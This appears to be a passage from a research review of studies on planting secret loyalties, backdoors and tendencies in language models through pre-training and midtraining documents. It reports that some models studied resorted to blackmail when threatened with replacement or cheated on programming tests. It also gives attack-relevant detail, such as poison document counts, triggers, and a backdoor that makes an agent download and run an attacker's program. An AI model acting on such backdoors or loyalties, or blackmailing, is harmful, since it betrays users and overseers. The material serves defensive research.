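Two follow-up papers from late 2026 complicate the earlier results. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered the most medical fifth out of the training text and trained models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters on the rest. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

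They compared filtering whole documents with three stronger measures. The first hides individual medical tokens instead of removing documents. The second filters documents and then applies an unlearning method after pre-training. The third, their own, filters documents and interrupts pre-training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text.

| Method | Tokens needed, 113-million model | Tokens needed, 1-billion model |
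|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Hiding medical tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering with suppression during pre-training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

After filtering alone, the largest model needed about 100,000 tokens to catch up, or 0.0005% of the amount it had trained on. This is far fewer than the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, probably mostly because the studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning how they are written, but it needs the facts to answer expert questions. Hidden behaviours may differ in the same way, since praising a company takes much less knowledge than working out what serves its interests.

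In the largest model, relearning took 20 times as much fine-tuning after suppression as after filtering alone, but in the smallest it took only three times as much. The same documents had been removed from the training data in both cases, so the amount of fine-tuning needed depends on more than which documents a model has read.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with one weight to show that a model can know nothing about a task and still learn it in a single training step. The model predicts aX from an input X, where a is the weight and the correct answer is X. At a = 0 the prediction is always zero, so it reveals nothing about the answer. The error is ½(a − 1)², and one training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, which removes the error.

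Rosati and colleagues then retested two of O'Brien and colleagues' models. A language model multiplies two sets of weights to determine which earlier words to attend to. Doubling one set and halving the other leaves every output the same but changes how far each training step moves the model. The team rescaled the weights in this way before fine-tuning for 293 steps on questions about the removed subject.

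| Model | Rescaling | Steps to 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | Slows learning | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | None | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | Speeds learning | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling the weights let the filtered model match the unfiltered one on the training questions, and made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once weight scale is accounted for. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the original unfiltered one on new questions, although with three runs each that gap could be chance. The attack was also about a thirtieth as long as the original attack. But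 the retest does show that missing knowledge need not be the only reason one model needs more fine-tuning than another.

The timing of documents may also matter. In small experiments with Pythia-160M, Rosati and colleagues placed a fixed amount of target data at different points during training on other data. The model tended to need less fine-tuning to recover the target skill afterwards when that data came later. If planted documents behave the same way, an attacker would need less fine-tuning after planting them in midtraining than after planting the same documents near the start of pre-training.

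### From restored knowledge to poisoned examples

The persona experiments test which behaviour a model infers from a few examples that fit several explanations, whereas the filtering experiments measure how much data it takes to restore missing knowledge.

Betley and colleagues could not calculate how much GPT-4.1's existing knowledge reduced the fine-tuning data needed, because they had no version of the model without knowledge of the 19th century or the dictator. Without one, nobody can tell whether the 90 facts replaced 100 explicit examples or 10,000. Comparing famous people with obscure ones helps only a little, since they differ in many ways besides how much text exists about them.

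The filtering experiments do include a model that lacks the relevant knowledge, but their attackers were teaching it a whole field rather than a tendency. A field contains thousands of separate facts, while loyalty to one company may require only a few dozen. Suppose an attacker needs 40 examples to teach an uninformed model about the company and 60 more to make it secretly favour the company. Pre-training on the company can remove the need for at most the first 40, unless it also makes the other 60 more informative.

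An auditor might have no reason to remove those 40 examples anyway, since they could be plain questions and answers about what the company sells. Pre-training would then reduce the total amount of data the attacker adds, but not the part most likely to reveal the attack. The persona experiments suggest that pre-training can help with that part too, by letting harmless facts replace explicit examples, but they did not compare how many of each are needed.

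### A matched test with a filtered model

Researchers could make the missing comparison by filtering the pre-training data. They would train one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with all text about one real soft-drink company removed, then plant the same secret preference in both and compare the half-success counts. This would complement the earlier design with an invented company, because it would measure the combined effect of everything a model ordinarily learns about a principal.

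The two models could also differ in how fast they learn in general, as the work on rescaling shows. To correct for this, researchers could plant the same preference for a second company that both models know. The half-success counts below are invented.

| | Removed company | Company both models know |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 80 | 75 |
| Filtered model | 200 | 90 |

The filtered model needs 2.5 times as many examples as the unfiltered one for the removed company, but it also needs 1.2 times as many for the other company. Dividing the first ratio by the second leaves a factor of about 2.1 due to the missing knowledge. Researchers should also choose the best learning rate for each model separately, as Glarou and Jaggi did, and repeat the comparison at several checkpoints.

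Removing every mention of a company from the pre-training data would be difficult, since news reports and recipes mention soft drinks in passing. If the filter missed some of these mentions, the model trained on the filtered data would still know a little about the company, and the test would underestimate the effect.

A cheaper version could avoid another pre-training run by starting from the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues have released. Neither has been trained as an assistant, so both would first need the same basic fine-tuning. Researchers could then train each model to switch to German whenever a message concerns the subject that was filtered out and, in a separate run, whenever it concerns a subject that the filter left alone. This behaviour is harmless, and the messages would only have to mention the subject in general terms. The experiment would measure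 only whether knowing a concept reduces the number of poisoned examples needed to make it a trigger, and by how much. A loyalty requires much more than that.

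## Can documents read before fine-tuning change what the same examples teach?

In the trading experiments mentioned earlier, Baines and colleagues added documents about a motive, rather than filtering knowledge out, and then fine-tuned every model on the same examples. These experiments come closest to the test that Kwon proposed.

### One decision, two motives

In the study's invented sea-trading world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. Its motive could be to follow a rulebook called the Charter, or it could be profit, which means choosing the cheapest crew. Under the Charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three runs that week and has any speciality the run requires. The job goes to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year. Further rules settle ties, and none of the Charter's rules involve price.

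Suppose two crews qualify, one with two runs this year and the other with nine. If the first asks for 200 coins and the second for 300, both motives lead to the first crew, so readers can't tell from the choice which motive the dispatcher acted on. If the prices are swapped, each motive leads to a different crew. The team could therefore make any example ambiguous or clear by changing only the prices.

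Training had three stages:

1. In midtraining, the models learned from memos, manuals, news articles and similar documents about dispatchers with one of the two motives, mixed half and half with general text. The controls had only general text.
2. All the models then had the same 100 million tokens of ordinary assistant training.
3. Finally, the team fine-tuned them on 8,192 trading decisions. Each answer is a single line that names the crew and gives no reason.

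The test had 3,000 decisions on which the motives lead to different choices. On average, the Charter's crew cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew.

The largest model was GLM-4.5-Air, with about 110 billion parameters. It was trained on 190 million tokens of documents, or about 47,000 documents shown four times each. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of decisions in which the model chose the Charter's crew, and the second is the percentage in which it chose the cheapest crew. In the remaining decisions, it chose another crew or gave an unreadable answer.

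| Documents | Before the 8,192 examples | All examples ambiguous | 2% clearly favour profit | 2% clearly favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the Charter | 33 / 14 | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| None (control) | 16 / 7 | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| About profit | 19 / 30 | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

### What the ambiguous examples taught

After fine-tuning on the same ambiguous examples, the model first trained on Charter documents followed the Charter 90% of the time, while the model first trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The control model followed the Charter 37% of the time and chose the cheapest crew 55% of the time.

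The Charter model and the control looked more alike before they were trained on the examples. Each chose the Charter's crew a little more than twice as often as the cheapest crew, though the comparison is rough because more than half of the control's answers were unreadable. After training, the Charter model favoured the Charter by 13 to 1, while the control favoured profit by 3 to 2. The documents' influence on the choice between the motives became much clearer once the examples had taught the models to do the task.

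Changing what the examples taught took many documents. In Gemma-3-12B, Charter-following after ambiguous examples was 18% with 1 million tokens of documents, 39% with 5 million, 49% with 19 million and 65% with 50 million, while the controls ranged from 18% to 29%. At the average length of these documents, 1 million tokens is about 250 documents shown four times, and that amount had no visible effect. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, but theirs contained the trigger and the response, and it seems to take far more text to have an effect by describing a motive.

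The documents did not noticeably change how Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, generalised from ambiguous examples. After training on 50 million tokens about the Charter, it chose the Charter's crew 12% of the time, compared with 9% for its control. The model was able to learn the rules, since it followed the Charter about 95% of the time when every fine-tuning example clearly demonstrated them.

### A few examples to the contrary

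The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous examples (2%) with clear examples of the opposite motive. The rate at which the Charter model followed the Charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the rate at which the profit model chose the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%.

Baines and colleagues say that both preferences reversed, but the profit model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the Charter's crew (46% against 38%). The control given the same 164 Charter examples chose the cheapest crew only 9% of the time, so the profit documents had a large effect. The Charter documents had a much smaller effect. The model that read them chose the Charter's crew 13% of the time, compared with 5% for its control.

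Odds make it easier to compare the effects of documents and examples. The control chose the Charter's crew over the cheapest at odds of 37 to 55. The Charter documents multiplied these odds by about 19, and the 164 profit examples divided them by about 12. If the two effects simply multiplied, as evidence does in the earlier Bayesian illustration, a model trained on both would be almost evenly split, but the actual model favoured profit by about 6 to 1. For the profit documents, the same calculation predicts that 41% of the choices between the two crews would go to the Charter's, and the result was 45%. There was only one training run per condition, so the failed prediction for the Charter documents could be chance. It could also mean that the invented Charter was easier to override than a motive as familiar as saving money.

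The team gives three sizes for the conflicting data: 45,000 tokens with its opening chart of the GLM-4.5-Air result, 80,000 in its introduction, and 180,000 in an appendix that compares several model sizes. The examples are 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so 164 of them should contain between 49,000 and 197,000 tokens, which makes the lowest figure look too small. The middle figure fits one pass through examples averaging about 490 tokens, and the highest may count both training passes. All three are less than 0.1% of 190 million. The models learned only from the answers, which make up about 2% of each example and total fewer than 4,000 tokens per pass.

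Increasing the documents about the Charter from 190 million tokens to 1 billion hardly helped. After the same conflicting examples, the model followed the Charter 17% of the time, up from 13%. Most of the benefit of midtraining disappeared even when the clear examples were balanced, with 10% of all examples favouring the Charter, 10% favouring profit and the rest ambiguous.

### How many examples were the documents worth?

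The team also ran the controls with 164 clear examples, which makes it possible to estimate how many examples would have the same effect as the documents. The table gives the percentage of decisions that followed the Charter.

| Model | Document tokens | Control, ambiguous examples | Charter documents, ambiguous examples | Control, 164 clear Charter examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 50 million | 22% | 65% | 65% |
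| Gemma-3-27B | 190 million | 43% | 75% | 85% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 37% | 90% | 77% |

The documents had the same effect as 164 clear examples in Gemma-3-12B, somewhat fewer in Gemma-3-27B, and somewhat more in GLM-4.5-Air. These comparisons are rough because the Gemma-3-27B controls with ambiguous examples varied between 26% and 43% across runs with different amounts of general text. Still, this is about as close as existing research comes to measuring how many fine-tuning examples a set of documents can replace.

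Replacing clear examples with documents would require an attacker to supply much more data. For Gemma-3-12B, about 12,500 documents replaced 164 clear examples, or roughly 76 documents per example, and they made up half of the midtraining data. The documents would be useful mainly if an auditor was likely to notice the clear examples in the fine-tuning set. An auditor who read 100 random examples from the set of 8,192 would have about an 87% chance of seeing at least one of the 164. With documents and ambiguous examples, the auditor could read the entire set and find only choices that are correct by both standards. The study therefore gives more support to the claim that priming makes fine-tuning data less noticeable than to the claim that an attack using it takes fewer resources overall.

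The 2% result also suggests that defenders might be able to cancel an influence planted earlier by adding a few clear examples of good behaviour. In the trading world, the conflicting examples covered exactly the kind of decision that the test measured, but a defender who suspects a secret loyalty may not know the principal or the situations that matter. If the loyalty has a trigger, examples without the trigger would not contradict it. The fragility of the planted influence could be a bigger problem for the attacker, because ordinary fine-tuning data may contain conflicting examples by chance.

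### Rules that no example demonstrated

A broad loyalty has to work in situations that the fine-tuning examples do not cover. Baines and colleagues tested a simple version of this by fine-tuning models on examples that all clearly followed the Charter. Only five of the Charter's seven rules for choosing a crew ever determined the outcome in these examples, and the other two rules appeared only in the documents.

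On decisions that depended on those two rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the Charter 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The models learned something from documents alone, but much less reliably than from examples.

Part of that gain came from documents that work through a case and so resemble examples. When the team replaced the worked cases for the two rules with general descriptions of the same length, the gain shrank "by a factor of 0.73" for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 for Gemma-3-27B. It is unclear whether these figures are the share of the gain that was lost or the share that was left. A separate experiment with Gemma-3-12B is clearer. After ambiguous examples, the usual documents raised Charter-following from 22% to 65%, but documents without worked cases raised it only to 37%. For an attacker, a document that shows a loyal assistant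 at work would probably be more effective than one that only describes it, but also easier for a filter to recognise.

The team repeated the test with an imaginary programming language called Python 4. Fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of its rules, and another four appeared only in the documents. One demonstrated rule requires programmers to state how many bytes a value needs. Models fine-tuned on the examples alone learned this rule poorly. The table shows how often models followed the rule on problems written to test it.

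| Model | Control, no examples | Control, 1,024 examples | Documents, no examples | Documents, 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0% | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0% | 7% | 31% | 85% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0% | 9% | 31% | 66% |

The same examples added between 33 and 54 percentage points in the models trained on the documents, but less than 10 in the controls. The documents seem to have primed the models to learn a harmless skill. The combination may have worked so much better because the documents explain how to work out the number of bytes, while the examples only show the numbers. The controls learned two of the other demonstrated rules almost perfectly from the examples alone, so the documents could add little for those rules.

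By contrast, the models followed the four undemonstrated rules less often after fine-tuning. GLM-4.5-Air followed them 75% of the time after training on the documents alone, 68% after 256 examples and 50% after 1,024. Gemma-4-12B's rate fell from 48% to 9%. The team found this surprising. One possible reason is that the examples solved every problem without these rules, so the models learned to do without them. If so, fine-tuning on only part of a planned behaviour could weaken the rest of it.

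### Testing whether documents and examples work together

A model may favour something after midtraining simply because the documents praised it. Priming requires more: the documents must increase the effect of the fine-tuning examples. Baines and colleagues express this as an interaction, which can be written as

interaction = (T_both − T_examples) − (T_documents − T_neither)

where T measures how strongly a model shows some trait. The first bracket is the effect of the documents on models that also had the examples, and the second is their effect on models that did not. If the documents add 30 points with the examples and 10 without them, the interaction is 20 points. If they add the same amount either way, it is zero and there is no priming.

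The team calculated this while reproducing work by Li and colleagues, who had found that the same fine-tuning can lead to different values depending on which documents a model was trained on first. The documents linked a liking for cream cheese to either affordability or America, and the fine-tuning examples favoured cream cheese. The experiment tested whether models would then favour affordable things, or America, more generally.

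Across six models and two traits, six of the twelve interactions were clearly positive, one was borderline and five could have been zero. The largest, 0.199, was for affordability in Mistral Nemo, which had almost no interaction for America (0.010). Llama had the largest interaction for America (0.160) and none for affordability. In three models, the America documents made the model more pro-American without the cream-cheese examples than with them. Documents can change what examples teach, but nobody can yet predict when they will.

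In the same reproduction, documents gave more protection against conflicting examples than they had in the trading world. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on documents about good principles and then on examples that followed them. The model then misbehaved in 6% of tests that tempted it to. Replacing 2% of the examples with bad ones raised this to 31%, compared with 65% for a model trained on the same examples without the documents. With 20% bad examples, the model trained on documents misbehaved in 67% of tests, the same as before any of this training. Qwen3-32B returned to its starting level only when 80% of the examples were bad. Some of the extra protection may be due to the other examples, which clearly supported the documents in these tests but were neutral in the trading world.

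### Confining a behaviour to a new word

Documents can also influence where a model applies what it learns. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) uses them defensively, building on a method called inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, developers who have to train on flawed data tell the model during training that it is supposed to misbehave. The model then tends to associate the bad behaviour with that instruction, and behaves better when the instruction is removed.

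The team replaced the instruction with a neologism, a new token that had no meaning before midtraining. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 300 million tokens of documents describing AI systems that may misbehave in a special context marked by this token but behave normally everywhere else. They then fine-tuned the model on 18,447 examples of dangerous advice, with the token in the prompt, and tested it without the token.

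The model gave dangerous advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a control given the same prompts and examples but not the documents. On broader tests of misbehaviour, the figures were 17% and 41%. The model still carried over harmless habits from the same examples, such as answering in German. So the documents changed which parts of the training the model applied outside the special context.

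An attacker can make a backdoor hard to notice by confining its behaviour to one context, but this method did not fully confine it. Near-trigger accuracy was poor, with the rate of dangerous advice rising from 21% to between 38% and 51% when prompts described a similar-sounding context without using the token. The settings that worked at 120 billion parameters also did not work consistently at 30 billion, and gave mixed results at 550 billion.

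Some of the benefit had little to do with the content of the documents. Documents in which the special context made no difference, or only made the AI talk about baking or a famous bridge, still reduced dangerous advice by about 9 points and broader misbehaviour by 13. Documents about unsafe behaviour reduced them by 32 and 20 points. An experiment on priming therefore needs control documents that also introduce something new. Otherwise, researchers could attribute an effect to the content when it comes from novelty alone.

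Ordinary inoculation prompting uses no documents and relies instead on what the model already knows about harmful assistants. It did better on dangerous advice and about as well on the broader tests. A concept from ordinary pre-training was therefore at least as useful here as one that took 300 million tokens to plant, which fits Kwon's view that attackers may not need to plant anything about a well-known principal. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also uses no documents. It trains only the numbers that represent the new token and freezes the rest of the model, so the token's meaning has to draw on concepts the model already has.

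### When models miss the word "not"

With more documents, the neologism method first improved and then got worse. In a separate series of runs, the rate of dangerous advice was lowest, at 26%, with 300 million tokens, and rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the cause is negation neglect, a weakness found by other researchers in which models trained on documents often fail to learn that a statement is denied or holds only under some condition. Each document described misbehaviour and restricted it to the special context. With enough repetition, the misbehaviour may have become more prominent than the restriction. The team did not test this explanation.

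If it is right, planted text about an assistant that favours a drinks company only when nobody is checking might produce a model that favours the company all the time, which would be easy to notice. A report that condemns secretly loyal assistants could also teach a model to act like them, because it still describes their behaviour. The trading experiments avoided this problem because the Charter documents never mentioned the profit motive in order to reject it, and the profit documents never did so with the Charter.

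### Knowing a motive without acting on it

Baines and colleagues also replaced the supervised examples with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous decisions. They used Gemma-4-26B-A4B and added the weight changes from midtraining to a finished assistant. The full results show that, with supervised examples, the Charter documents increased Charter-following from 20% to 40%, but the paper's text gives the gain as 34%. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the gain was only 8%, and both the Charter model and the control came to prefer the cheapest crew.

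When the model was allowed to reason first, the documents gave it a moderate advantage, which shrank slightly during reinforcement learning. The model often mentioned the Charter in its reasoning, sometimes in phrases that had appeared only in the documents, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The team could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always remove the influence of documents. When O'Brien and colleagues rewarded models for dangerous advice, the model trained on the most varied documents gave such advice at a rate close to zero without the token in every run. Ordinary inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. Their prompts included the token throughout training, so the model could link the behaviour to it, whereas the trading prompts had no such cue.

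Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that training on documents can deeply change what a model believes about plain facts, though the trading model's behaviour could suggest that the effect is only superficial. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 machine-written documents per false fact, mixed with as much ordinary web text, for 24 facts of varying plausibility. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model used the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and took it into account when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. It also kept most of the false beliefs after a warning that the training had contained something false, and after a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. When the same facts were stated in a system prompt instead, the model often abandoned them under this pressure.

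The plausibility of the false facts made a large difference. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. The team also trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes detected most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended.

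Claims about an obscure or invented drinks company would be plausible to the model, since nothing in its earlier training contradicts them, so an attacker could probably make the model believe them firmly. But a loyal model must also care about the company's interests, not just know what they are. Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts and leave open whether documents can implant values as deeply.

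## Do tendencies and backdoors from pre-training survive later training?

After an attacker plants documents in the pre-training data, the developer trains the model on millions of other examples. The documents can reduce the amount of poisoned fine-tuning data a later attack needs only if some of their effect remains when that fine-tuning begins, and a backdoor is useful to an attacker only if it lasts until the model is released. Researchers have tested whether later training removes general tendencies, such as a readiness to deceive people, and backdoors with fixed triggers. Tendencies usually weaken without disappearing, while backdoors sometimes become stronger even when all the later data is clean.

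### Documents about good and bad AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about AI changes how a model behaves when it is told that it is an AI. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The baseline model was trained on ordinary text, including text about AI, and came from the same pre-training run as the unfiltered model of O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. For a filtered model, the team removed text about AI, which was about 9% of the pre-training data.

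Two more models were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. In one model's documents, the AI takes the aligned option, such as accepting that its developers may replace it. In the other's, it takes the misaligned option, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals.

The test had 4,174 questions of this kind, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. Articles and podcasts about AI safety were the source of 2,671 questions, and for each of these the team had written an average of about 2,800 aligned documents and about 2,800 misaligned ones. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

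On the article questions, the baseline model chose the misaligned answer 45% of the time. The rate was 51% with the misalignment documents, 31% with AI text filtered out and 9% with the alignment documents. On the textbook questions, the alignment documents lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, but the misalignment documents had no effect. Random guessing would give a rate of 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that the model became inclined to misbehave.

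### What was left after post-training

The team then post-trained every model the same way, with two passes over 2.15 million conversations followed by about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. It also trained models that had the documents only in midtraining, or only in a billion tokens added at the end. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer on the article questions.

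| Documents | When the model read them | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| None, AI text filtered out | – | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Misalignment | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misalignment | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misalignment | Final billion tokens | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Alignment | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Alignment | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
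| Alignment | Final billion tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Post-training narrowed the gaps between the models but did not close them. The model trained on alignment documents throughout was 36 points below the baseline before post-training and 22 points below it afterwards. When the documents were used only in midtraining, the gap shrank from 39 points to 11. Documents introduced late had the largest effect at first but lost more of it, so testing just before post-training would overstate their lasting effect.

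The models trained on documents throughout had 5.5 billion tokens of them, and the others had only 0.5 billion, so the difference in how long the effect lasted could be due to the number of tokens instead of early planting.

The post-training was also a fairly weak test. Its safety examples mostly taught the models to refuse toxic or dangerous requests, while the evaluation questions were about deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch explains why the models trained on alignment documents got slightly worse. Training directly against deception might have removed more of the difference between the models. The team did no reinforcement learning and trained only one model per condition.

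Other changes from the documents did not last as well. Before post-training, the models differed somewhat on questionnaires about traits such as manipulativeness, but post-training removed most of those differences. After post-training, another 728 million tokens of fine-tuning on Python and multiple-choice questions hardly changed the answers to the main questions.

### Why did the misalignment documents backfire?

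The strangest result in the table is in the third row, where the model trained throughout on text about misbehaving AIs ended up less misaligned than the baseline (27% against 35%). It was also less misaligned on the textbook questions (19% against 29%) and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless (21% against 34%).

Tice and colleagues draw their suggested explanation from research on toxic text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes models trained on varying amounts of it. Models trained on more toxic text were better at recognising toxicity, and their internal features for it were less entangled with features for other things. They produced more toxic output at first, but standard methods for reducing toxicity then worked better on them.

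If a model represents insults and blunt but honest criticism with the same feature, training that discourages insults will also discourage the criticism, and training that rewards the criticism will bring back some of the insults. A model that has read many insults can represent them separately, so later training can suppress them without affecting much else. Reading about deceptive AIs might likewise give a model a clear concept of deception that post-training can act on. The benefit seems to have a limit, since the toxicity study found signs that, beyond some amount, more toxic text makes toxic behaviour harder to steer.

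This explanation does not account for the models trained late on the misalignment documents. They finished about 10 points above the baseline, so training on text about misbehaviour does not always make it easier to remove. These models were trained on far fewer of the documents, perhaps too few to form a clear concept.

The misalignment rate also began to fall before post-training. It dropped substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the training data still contained misalignment documents at the same rate as before. The team has no clear explanation for the drop, but midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so the model may partly have been learning how to take the test.

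Making a concept easier to target may help both developers and attackers. A developer could use a model's clear concept of deception to train deception away, while an attacker could use it to bring deception out. The second possibility is close to the priming hypothesis. In a relevant experiment, described in the paper's appendix, the team fine-tuned its four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips about extreme sports. Earlier research had shown that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely.

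All four models started to misbehave widely, and none was consistently more or less resistant than the rest. The misalignment documents had not made the model noticeably easier to corrupt, and the alignment documents had not protected it. This is some evidence against the priming hypothesis. However, the team did not vary the amount of bad advice, and a large amount could have hidden a difference that would appear with only a few examples.

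### Does the effect reach beyond similar questions?

A follow-up, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), added reinforcement learning, which the original study lacked. The researchers started from a pre-trained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' alignment documents and another on 230,000 misalignment documents. Each set contained about 340 million tokens. A third copy skipped this step. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

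On the original study's questions, the alignment copy still did best and the misalignment copy worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller again on the textbook questions.

In ordinary conversations, the content of the documents mattered much less. The researchers ran seven chat tests, including one built from real conversations that tend to provoke deceptive answers. The alignment and misalignment copies differed clearly on only two. The alignment copy was less likely to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it, but the misalignment copy did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both copies did at least as well as the copy trained on neither set. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly on tests where the model carries out tasks, such as programming problems that it can pass only by cheating.

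OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made alignment failures more salient to the model, so it needed fewer examples to learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. This resembles the explanation for the toxicity results, which the post cites. But the third copy had no extra documents, so the gain could also come from extra training in general. In the experiment by O'Brien, Young and colleagues, even documents about baking reduced dangerous advice. OpenAI also warns that the documents may have made the models better at noticing when they are being tested, rather than better behaved.

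Anthropic got a more lasting effect with different documents and different reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the written principles that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on a large set of these reduced the share of tests in which the model resorted to blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

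The team then applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a small Claude model, three trained on such documents and one not. The versions that started out better behaved stayed ahead throughout. But this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the models in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, which neither supported nor opposed what its documents had taught. An attacker could expect later training to be neutral, as OpenAI's was, or to work against the documents, since no developer would knowingly reward a secret loyalty.

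Kutasov and colleagues also conclude that, in situations its safety training did not cover, a model falls back on what pre-training taught it to expect of an AI. Almost all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools, and the models misbehaved when they had tools and a task to carry out. They misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. If the conclusion is right, backdoors should be more likely to survive later training, because clean training data almost never contains their triggers.

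### Backdoors that outlast clean training

*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that planted backdoors can last. According to Hu and colleagues, it showed that poisoning a small fraction of the pre-training data could give chatbots unwanted behaviours that survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. However, in an appendix to their study of poison counts, Souly and colleagues report a backdoor that did not persist.

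Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor could also survive the training that turns a model into an agent. Their backdoor makes the model run a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and executes it on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pre-training corpus. All later training used clean data and consisted of about 150,000 fine-tuning examples, 9,369 preference pairs and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks.

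The best-known result is a success rate of about 92% in the largest model, counting a prompt as a success if the behaviour appeared in any of 32 attempts. The paper's appendix also gives the rate per attempt, which compares better with studies that sample one answer per prompt. The table shows both rates after all training, averaged over three seeds. One trigger was a kind of file path that can turn up in a user's ordinary request, and the other was a rare string of characters that the attacker has to place where the model will read it.

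| Trigger | Model size | In any of 32 attempts | Per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary file path | 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary file path | 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4B | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 4-billion-parameter model ran the harmful command about half the time (37% to 62%, depending on the seed). This is still a serious backdoor, because an agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The rare string was much less reliable, producing the command in 1.8% of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 44% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes were concentrated on a minority of prompts.

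With the file-path trigger, the largest model ran the command in 3.8% of attempts just after pre-training, 48.7% after clean fine-tuning, 48.3% after preference training and 50.9% after reinforcement learning. The backdoor rarely showed until clean fine-tuning had taught the model the chat format, and neither later stage removed it.

The results depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. The results above come from documents that state the link between trigger and command in ordinary technical prose. When Hu and colleagues used documents that imitate conversations in which an assistant runs the command, the largest model's rate for the file-path trigger was only 0.1% per attempt. They suggest that training on clean conversations overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way, but not something the model has learned as a fact.

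This fits Kwon's argument in one respect, since documents that described a behaviour led to that behaviour after ordinary fine-tuning, with no poisoned fine-tuning examples. But these documents named the exact condition and command. A document about loyalty to a soft-drink company can't list everything a loyal assistant should do, and the team leaves open whether behaviours that don't reduce to a fixed string would last as well.

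### How much poison does it take to last?

The poison fraction of 0.1% here amounts to roughly 500,000 documents. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to make models of similar sizes write gibberish, which they measured without any post-training. When Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents, the harmful command did not appear after post-training in any of five runs covering all three model sizes. With 2,500 documents, it appeared for 0% to 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

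The team published no measurements from before fine-tuning for the runs with 250 documents. Those models may never have learned the backdoor, perhaps because a specific command takes more documents to learn than gibberish, or they may have learned it and then lost it during fine-tuning. Either way, 250 documents are not always enough to plant a backdoor that remains in the finished model.

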